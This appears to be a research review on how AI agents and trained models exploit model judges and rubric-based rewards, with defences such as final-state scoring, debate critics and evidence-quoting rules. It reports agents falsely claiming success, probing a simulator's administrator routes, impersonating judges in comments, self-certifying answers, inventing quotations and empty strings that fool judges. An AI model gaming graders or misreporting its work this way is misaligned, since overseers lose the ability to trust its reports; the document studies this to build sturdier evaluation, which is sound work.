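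*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found a similar problem in a narrower setting. Seven judges had to decide whether an agent had passed the right value, such as a vehicle's ID number, to a tool. They often rejected correct values when they couldn't see where the agent had got them. When the source was hidden and a wrong value was visible, every judge tested performed at chance or worse. Telling the judges the expected value and the reason for it made them accept values they had rejected before. That information should come from the environment, since an agent that wrote it could presumably justify a wrong value the same way.

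Withholding the agent's text doesn't guarantee better judgment either. Advani removed the agent's closing message, and then everything the agent had written in ordinary language, but the judges still scored no higher than 0.65. The remaining tool outputs may have been enough for a careful reader, but these judges couldn't use them well.

One compromise is to reveal the agent's reasoning only after a first verdict. *Trilemma* (2026), which looks for deception by office agents, has one judge label the agent's visible behaviour without seeing its reasoning. A second judge reads the reasoning only in flagged cases, to check whether the agent knew its claim was false. A designer could adapt this to judge whether a run succeeded by recording a verdict without the reasoning, then showing the reasoning to a second judge only to help it find evidence. To change a failure to a success, the second judge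 should have to cite the screenshot or tool result that justifies the change.

### Errors inside tool calls

Many agents work mostly through tool calls, such as "refund order 512, $40". A wrong argument in a call can ruin a run that still reads well. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls a judge's failure to notice a wrong argument "argument blindness", and its failure to notice a call to a nonexistent tool "hallucination blindness". The method starts with a correct run and damages it in one of nine ways, such as changing an argument, swapping a tool or cutting the run short. The undamaged version is therefore known to be the right answer, so no person has to label anything.

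*BabelJudge* reports no results for these nine tests. Its measurements cover ordinary text in four languages and use one small judge. KC's warning that a judge may prefer the smoother-sounding run even when its arguments are wrong is therefore still a hypothesis in that paper.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a scripted customer-support desk where the correct procedure is known exactly. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, each by inserting one fault into a correct run, such as looking up the policy for an invented product or issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged.

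A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these invisible faults, depending on the kind. That looks like partial success until one compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from. The judge flagged the clean runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

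Δ was zero for the reply-only judge on these four kinds of fault. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged nearly every run, clean or faulty.

The careful judge detected only 18% of the invented promises added to replies, and nearly all of those it caught used the same one of four added sentences. It had checked the steps as instructed and focused little on what the agent told the customer. A designer should therefore ask separately whether each step was right and whether the run supports each claim in the reply. A judge will probably do worse on real runs, because the test runs were short and tidy and the agent's reasoning contained no excuses for the faults.

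### Scoring from the final state

When code can read the result of a run, the run can be scored without relying on the agent's account of it. *OpenComputer* scores its tasks with programs that inspect the application, and uses a model judge only to help find bugs in those programs. *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares the database before and after the run, row by row, and uses a model to judge whether the changes are exactly those the task required. That model can still make mistakes, but it judges the database changes rather than the agent's description of its work.

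*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to false claims under this kind of scoring. An agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, and it can test designs on up to 200 drones. A simulator then flies 1,000 drones built to the agent's final design, and the score is the share that survive.

In 39 sessions, the agent claimed success with a design that clearly missed the target. One agent said its mission was complete and that it expected to beat the 75% threshold, but only 50.1% of its drones survived. The claim didn't help it because the simulator doesn't use the agent's report.

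However, some agents found weaknesses in the simulator's interface. The interface returned the experiment's internal name, which hinted at the designers' trap. Agents from 13 models repeated the name in their reports, in 20% to 62% of trials depending on the model. Seeing the name raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points. In some sessions, agents also tried to reset the game through an administrator's route after a failed submission. The team hid the name and blocked agents' access to the administrator's routes. Designers who replace a judge with code need to check everything the agent can read or call, including names that look harmless.

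Survival is also weak evidence of whether an agent understood the problem, so a separate judge scored the written explanations. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning.

Writing a program for every task takes a lot of work. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model tools to inspect the machine after the run, including its files and databases. It labels each piece of evidence by its source. A file read or a screenshot taken after the action counts as "attested", while the agent's completion message is only "asserted". The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but fixed rules prevent it from marking a requirement as met on that evidence alone. In the Beppu task, the agent's statement about March 30 would lead the verifier to check the booking page, but only the date on that page could show whether the requirement was met.

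Sun and colleagues compared this with a judge that used the same model but only read the run:

| Environment | FPR, reading only | FPR, VeriCUA | Recall, reading only | Recall, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

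False positives fell by at least half, and recall dropped in only one environment, by less than four points. Better evidence therefore avoided most of the loss of recall that came with warnings. VeriCUA gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of runs, which are counted as failures in the table. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports, but the remaining fifth is a large share if an agent can learn which false reports get through.

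The fixed rules matter because a judge can find the right evidence and then ignore it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for checking the agent's work, then added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the run. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, then failed the run because of the note's claim that it was incomplete. In between two thirds and three quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

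The note had about half as much effect when it appeared mid-run, written as one of the agent's own messages. That position is closer to what an agent controls, though an agent's boast carries less authority than an expert's review. False notes of failure usually did more damage than false notes of success, which are the kind a reward-seeking agent would want.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction to distrust earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Designers can avoid part of this problem by leaving earlier reviews out of the judge's prompt and preventing the agent from editing that prompt's source files.

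## Letting an opponent contest the claim

A judge usually receives arguments only from the agent that would get the reward, and no other agent in the environment gains by pointing out a false claim. Debate adds a second agent that is rewarded when the first agent's claim fails.

### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), the original proposal, describes a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, after which a judge picks the winner. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent trained only to persuade does best by telling the truth, because its opponent could easily win by refuting a lie.

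The vault game can show how much this requires. Suppose the narrator accepts a false assertion with probability q, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. An opponent then contests every success. It finds the flaw in a false claim with probability d, and the narrator accepts a sound objection with probability a. The opponent also talks the narrator out of a share w of the honest successes. Honesty pays better when

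q(1 − da) < p(1 − w)

With the earlier figures (q = 0.3, p = 0.2) and w = 0.05, the opponent has to overturn about 37% of false successes. If it finds 80% of the flaws, the narrator has to accept 46% of its sound objections. That share rises to 95% if the agent discovers wording that works 80% of the time.

The opponent can find flaws only if it is capable enough and can see the relevant evidence. The judge has to check the objections instead of just being impressed by them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that the original debate proposal also requires judges to vote against any debater caught lying. The dispute also has to be about a fact. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing a restaurant for dinner, where a misleading argument may beat the right answer.

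### What experiments had shown by 2024

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training without an opponent. They rewarded two small models with automatic scores designed to imitate human ratings, then asked people to check the models' work under time limits. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions about long passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming problems, though the models barely improved at either task.

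The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. Nobody had asked either model to mislead people. Models rewarded for actually being correct misled people far less often.

An opponent can reverse this effect of persuasion. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, and the judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations. These were the judges' accuracies:

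| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. The model judge's accuracy then rose in debates but fell with a lone advocate, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Much of that gain probably came from debaters giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate consistently beat a lone advocate. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

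In other cases, the speaker argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as an agent in training would. When it argued alone, it was equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected some right ones.

A narrator falls between these two situations. It may have 200 records in its prompt and still overlook the one that matters, so an opponent that points to that record could help even though nothing is hidden from the narrator.

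### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, which none of the debate experiments up to 2024 described here had done. One model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge model whose parameters stayed fixed. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked each solution. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

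Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a designer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

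The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward favoured attacking them.

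A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the 2026 paper discusses, was less encouraging. Accuracy rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The paper suggests that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless the designer restricts the players.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them, to find out when a critic helps a judge. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

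In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but a designer can test the judge with and without a critic before adding one. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

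The two sides can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when the two sides worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. This result may not hold for an agent in training, which has a stake in the verdict and no reason to concede.

### How argument moves a judge the wrong way

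Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate about an unfamiliar technology. People improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after hearing a single advocate with no opponent. It fell by a similar amount after a debate, but that drop could have been due to chance.

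Even irrelevant remarks can raise a score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases to mathematics solutions that contained deliberate errors. All 14 model judges were susceptible, and scores rose by up to 8%. The most effective phrases suggested that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. These judges are old and the increases look small, but an agent trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit a small increase if it is reliable.

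People have the same weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed a crime. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training an agent against a model judge selects for persuasive wording in much the same way.

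Arguing for the true claim may also become less of an advantage as persuaders improve. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener was unsure. Arguing for the truth also gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders.

One remedy is to record which points each side has answered instead of relying on an overall impression. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) scored 192 political debates both ways. Language models dominated the readers' rankings but did substantially worse under formal rules of argument, where human debaters remained competitive.

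### When the opponent cannot help

A debater can argue for a false claim in many steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and arrange them so that neither side can tell which one. The opponent can then only guess, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. With 50 steps and one guess, it would find the error 2% of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a theoretical remedy in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the wrong one. A simpler option for a game designer is to limit how many reasons a player can give for an action.

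An opponent is also no help if it makes the same mistake as the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases where the decision model Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three larger language models was wrong in the same way. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, but the agreement is too strong to treat the models as independent.

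Discussion among judges can make this worse. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A challenger from a different model family is therefore a sensible default, provided it is also good at finding errors.

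The hardest case for narration is a question that has no answer yet. Unlike the correctness of a mathematics solution, whether acid eats through the vault's hinges in five minutes may depend only on the narrator's ruling. If the player argues that it does and the challenger argues that it doesn't, neither is lying, and the more persuasive model wins. Matrix games allow this kind of contest, but in a training environment the challenger should dispute only what the records or written rules can settle, and odds set by the designer should decide the rest.

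### A challenge at the vault

Suppose the player pours acid on the hinges and gives three reasons it should work: the hinges are thin iron, the acid is fresh, and nobody will come past for an hour. The designer set the starting chance of success at 20%. The narrator accepts all three reasons, adds five percentage points for each, and proposes a 35% chance, which means the player must roll 14 or more on a 20-sided die.

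The challenger receives the proposed ruling and the recorded state. It may write up to 100 words and must cite a record for every objection. It cites record 31, which states that a guard passes the vault every ten minutes. Code confirms that record 31 contains those words. The narrator then receives the player's reasons and the objection together in a fresh call. It drops the third reason, so the odds become 30% and the player needs at least 15. Code rolls a 14, so the hinges hold.

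The fresh call matters because a challenger that replied to the narrator's first ruling could win too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counter-argument when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they saw both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning also made them more likely to accept it, even when the reasoning was wrong.

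The check on quotations, borrowed from Khan and colleagues, stops the challenger from inventing a record about steel hinges. The challenger can still cite a true but irrelevant record, such as one of the vault's ten-year guarantee. The narrator must therefore decide whether a record is relevant to the action, and a trained challenger will look for irrelevant records that sound damaging.

If the challenger earns a point for every ruling it overturns, it will learn to contest honest play. If it also loses a point for every objection the narrator rejects, it does best to object only when it thinks the objection has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. It would still be rewarded for unfounded objections that persuade the narrator, so the designer should read a sample of the upheld ones. An untrained challenger would not have this incentive, but in preliminary experiments, Kenton et al. (2026)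 found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic.

A challenge adds at most two calls, one for the objection and one for the new ruling. Challenging every turn could triple the number of adjudicator calls, whereas challenging one turn in ten would add at most 20%. A challenge is worthwhile when the ruling affects the score and depends on a written record that code can't compare directly with the player's claim. Challenging a ruling on whether a door is locked wastes calls, because code can look that up.

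Before adding a challenger, the designer should also try spending the money on a better judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on marking answers right or wrong, no debate beat its strongest member judging alone. The best single judge was more accurate than every debate and all but one jury, which led by 0.06 percentage points, and the single judge needed a third of the computation. To compare the options for a narrator, the designer can adapt Mohammadi's test by inserting false premises into correct rulings and running the unaltered rulings alongside them.

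## Rewarding written answers with a model judge

An agent that gives medical advice or derives a formula produces only text, with no database for code to inspect. Designers therefore often have a model judge read the answer, and they use the judge's score as the training reward. Training then reinforces any sentence that raises the score, whether or not it improves the answer.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

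Designers usually give the judge a rubric, which is a list of written criteria with weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, calculate the reward for an answer y to a question x as

R(x, y) = Σ wⱼ gⱼ(x, y) / Σ⁺ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and gⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights, and Σ⁺ adds up only the positive ones. An answer with every desired property and no faults scores 1, and serious faults can push the score below zero.

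Suppose an agent has to write a plan for opening the vault. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining how the lock works, 6 for timing each step and 4 for a fallback, and it takes off 5 if the plan needs a tool the character doesn't have. A plan that only explains the lock scores 10/20, or 0.5. Now the agent adds the sentence "This plan also covers the timing and a fallback". A judge that mistakes this sentence for evidence that the plan includes both will award 1.0.

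Like a note added to an honest attempt, the claim takes the agent almost no effort. If an answer honestly earns a share s of the positive weight, and the judge accepts the claim for each missing criterion with probability q, the claim adds q(1 − s) to that share on average, so it adds the most to the worst answers. It also works on any topic. The agent would have to devise a new fallback for each vault, but it can use the same sentence every time to claim that it has one.

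Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets an advantage of (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Each answer gets a single score, so training reinforces every word of an above-average answer, whichever sentence raised the score. If seven plans score 0.5 and an eighth scores 0.7 because the judge accepted its claim about a fallback, the eighth has an advantage of 2.6 and the others −0.4. If the claim had raised the score by only 0.01, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by σ cancels the size of the gain. Scores in real groups vary more, which weakens this effect.

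### Empty answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case by accident while training a model on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only had to decide whether each response matched the reference answer. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

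The researchers then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. These were the shares that the judges accepted on one set, which covers many subjects:

| Judge | Average of ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
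| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

An empty opening, like a bare assertion at the vault, gets more reward than an honest attempt only if it succeeds more often. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" as an answer to these questions 69% of the time. If it graded real answers accurately, a model that got fewer than about two thirds of the questions right would get more reward by writing "Solution" every time. Training with a judge like this is therefore most dangerous on hard questions.

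Larger judges were often more vulnerable, as with the two Qwen models. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then credits the response with its own solution.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges to resist these strings. To 160,000 graded examples they added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled as wrong. None of the added examples included any of the ten test strings. The smaller retrained judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted none of the strings on the table's question set. It hadn't just learned to reject everything, since its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

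The added examples don't fully explain this result. A judge trained on the original 160,000 examples alone accepted only 0.1% of the strings on the same questions. The new examples mattered more on a set of open reasoning questions, where they reduced acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%. The larger retrained judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on those questions.

Several of these judges are now old. Persuasive sentences inside a full-length answer are harder to notice than empty answers, which are easy to spot on a chart of response length.

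### Answers that certify themselves

The clearest example is *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways of preparing small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for reinforcement learning on scores from a judge, Qwen3-32B. In both, the small model (the student) learned from a larger teacher that could see the rubric. In the first, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned at each token to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token.

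On science questions, the first recipe produced a model whose answers included praise for their own compliance with the rubric. The researchers searched the answers from training step 600 for phrases claiming correctness or agreement with the rubric. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

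| At step 600 | Student first copied the teacher's answers | Student first matched the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The flagged answers in the first column lost an average of 0.57 points each, more than half of the maximum score. One question asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its possible states. The answer stated that it presented the derivation, had clearly labelled sections and was at least 7,000 words long. It ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and the judge gave it 1.000. A model from the other recipe wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648. The claim about length should have been easy to catch, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens and 7,000 words of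 science would almost certainly not have fit.

Regrading could hardly have changed the average in the second column, because only 1.7% of answers were flagged and the rest kept their original scores. The column shows that this model rarely praised itself, but not that its other answers deserved their scores. A separate test on new questions gives better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini applied the evidence rule to every answer. The second recipe still scored higher, but by much less, with 0.735 against 0.682 for the model with 3 billion parameters and 0.829 against 0.815 for the one with 7 billion. The damage evidently varies a lot between runs and stages of training.

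Once self-praise is common, the reward does little to discourage it. At step 600 of the first recipe, all eight answers in a group received full rubric marks for 41.2% of questions. In those groups, any real derivation scored the same as one that was merely claimed, so the judge's scores didn't train the model to prefer real derivations.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the habit may have started with the teacher. They had told the teacher to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and its answers may have contained assurances alongside real content. A student that copied whole answers would have copied the assurances too, and the judge then rewarded them. In the second recipe, the student never had to reproduce one of the teacher's answers in full.

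A further run complicates this explanation. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score and asked the teacher for a complete answer, the student learned a different trick. It wrote instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The teacher's instructions seem to have influenced which trick the student learned, but the judge would have rewarded either one.

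### How long a shortcut takes to appear

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which phrases a judge overrates, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. The four features were self-praise, certain words, a particular format and phrases of blessing. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

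They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, including self-praise on both tasks. On the instruction task, it took 116 steps to exploit the favoured words, 301 to exploit the format and 478 to exploit self-praise. A designer who stopped a trial run of that task at step 400 would have thought self-praise wasn't a problem.

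The delay seems to depend on how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. At first, self-praise was rarer in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary learning did not make it more common. The model could already produce it, and did so 95% of the time when asked. In five of the six cases, including both with self-praise, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of when it appeared.

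The trained models also became worse at the task. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, the normally trained model scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. Some of the affected models declined little or not at all on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. The researchers suspect that the models' new habits also raised their scores from that judge.

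A bonus of half a point is large, and a real judge's preference for self-praise may be weaker or less consistent. The experiment shows how a model comes to exploit such a preference but doesn't measure how common the preference is.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A poor answer can score highly because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the answer meets every criterion on a list that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes.

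To find judge errors, the researchers trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit but all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
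|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent progress was false. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced the same pattern.

The judges made three main kinds of error, illustrated here with vault plans. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as it would if a plan named a fallback but left out its required cost. In 35%, it credited something that the answer never stated, as it would if it assumed that the writer had thought about the guard. In 29%, it accepted something too general or only related to the criterion, such as a remark that timing matters when the plan needed a time for each step. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as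 the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. None of these errors requires the agent to boast, so a search for self-praise would miss them.

To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same frontier models to compare a model's answers from before and after its medical training, which used the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

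The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer mentions far more easily than all the ways an answer could go wrong. The same model did keep improving on a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. But a fall in factual correctness is a serious problem in medicine, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix it.

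### Rubrics that reward an impossible answer

Because expert rubrics are expensive, many designers have a language model write them. These rubrics can fail when the honest answer is that nobody can tell. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 questions that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. Eleven models wrote rubrics for these questions. An attacking model then read each rubric and tried to write an unsupported answer that scored at least as high as an honest one.

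One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the probability can't be determined from the evidence, scored 36.

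On 150 of the questions, the attack's success rate ranged from 8% against rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% against those by GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are uncertain because a third model had to decide whether each attacking answer was unsupported. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that model's configuration raised the measured rate for the same rubrics and answers from 33% to 76% in one case and 67% in another. Carefully written rubrics that followed a record of what the evidence allowed resisted every attack on the harder set, so such questions can be graded fairly.

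The attacker could read the rubric, which an agent in training normally can't. But the agent is trained on many scores, and if invented numbers keep earning marks, it will learn to invent them. The vault game would have the same problem if it asked for the chance that the acid works and the rubric required a percentage, but the records gave no basis for an estimate.

Adding warnings about unsupported claims to the rubric writer's prompt didn't solve the problem. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead test each rubric for loopholes before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and a second model confirms that the answer is bad. A third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. In a simple case, the original rubric checked only the capital, so an answer that named Paris as France's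 capital but placed it in Asia got full marks.

With up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best alternative method. They also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training. The attacks happen before training, so they can't cover everything the trained model will discover.

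### Grader awareness in a frontier model

Most of these experiments train small open models. The best evidence about a frontier model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's awareness during training that its work would be graded. Anthropic's researchers looked for this awareness in coding tasks by translating the model's internal activity into short descriptions. Such translations can be wrong, so the researchers checked them against a second method. The version they studied differed somewhat from the one they released.

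The model rarely mentioned a grader in its text, but the internal descriptions often did, mostly in tasks where a language model graded its behaviour. Usually the model seemed only to expect a grade, but sometimes it seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions. Both kinds of awareness grew during training.

The researchers then suppressed the internal signals associated with being graded. The model became less likely to advertise its own good conduct, flag minor decisions as judgment calls or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the graders had rewarded these habits. Declaring that it had followed the instructions resembles the self-certifying answers in *OPD Before RL*, but is much milder because the model was still doing the work. The suppression mainly affected presentation and had little effect on the substance of the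 code.

Grader awareness was low in records of real use inside Anthropic. The findings did not make Anthropic concerned about the model's alignment, but it recommends monitoring grader awareness because it could make behaviour in training a poor guide to behaviour in use. Designers can test for this more simply by rewriting some training prompts to look like real requests. When Anthropic did this, the presentation habits and the reward both declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly.

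### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence against self-praise is to make the judge quote the text that satisfies each criterion. In *OPD Before RL*, this rule and an instruction to ignore bare claims together lowered the self-praising model's score from 0.830 to 0.422. Code then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer, which lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.404. The judge could therefore recognise most of the empty claims once it had to look for evidence.

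The researchers applied this rule only after training, so nobody knows how well it would work as a reward. An agent might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but wrong, since a quotation proves only that the answer contains certain words. False statements may still earn credit under a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion.

A second option is to add a criterion that deducts marks for self-praise. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues did something similar in their work on AdvancedIF, a benchmark for following instructions, after models began writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The deduction has to be large enough. If the judge notices the claim with probability d, and the deduction is a share v of the total positive weight, the claim stops paying when

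d · v > q(1 − s)

With q = 0.6 and d = 0.9, v has to exceed one third, or about 7 of the 20 points, for the plan that earns half its marks honestly, and two thirds for a plan with no content. The usual 5-point deduction for a fault wouldn't deter either plan. Someone also has to think of each trick in advance. For example, a rule against self-praise wouldn't have caught the answers that consisted of instructions.

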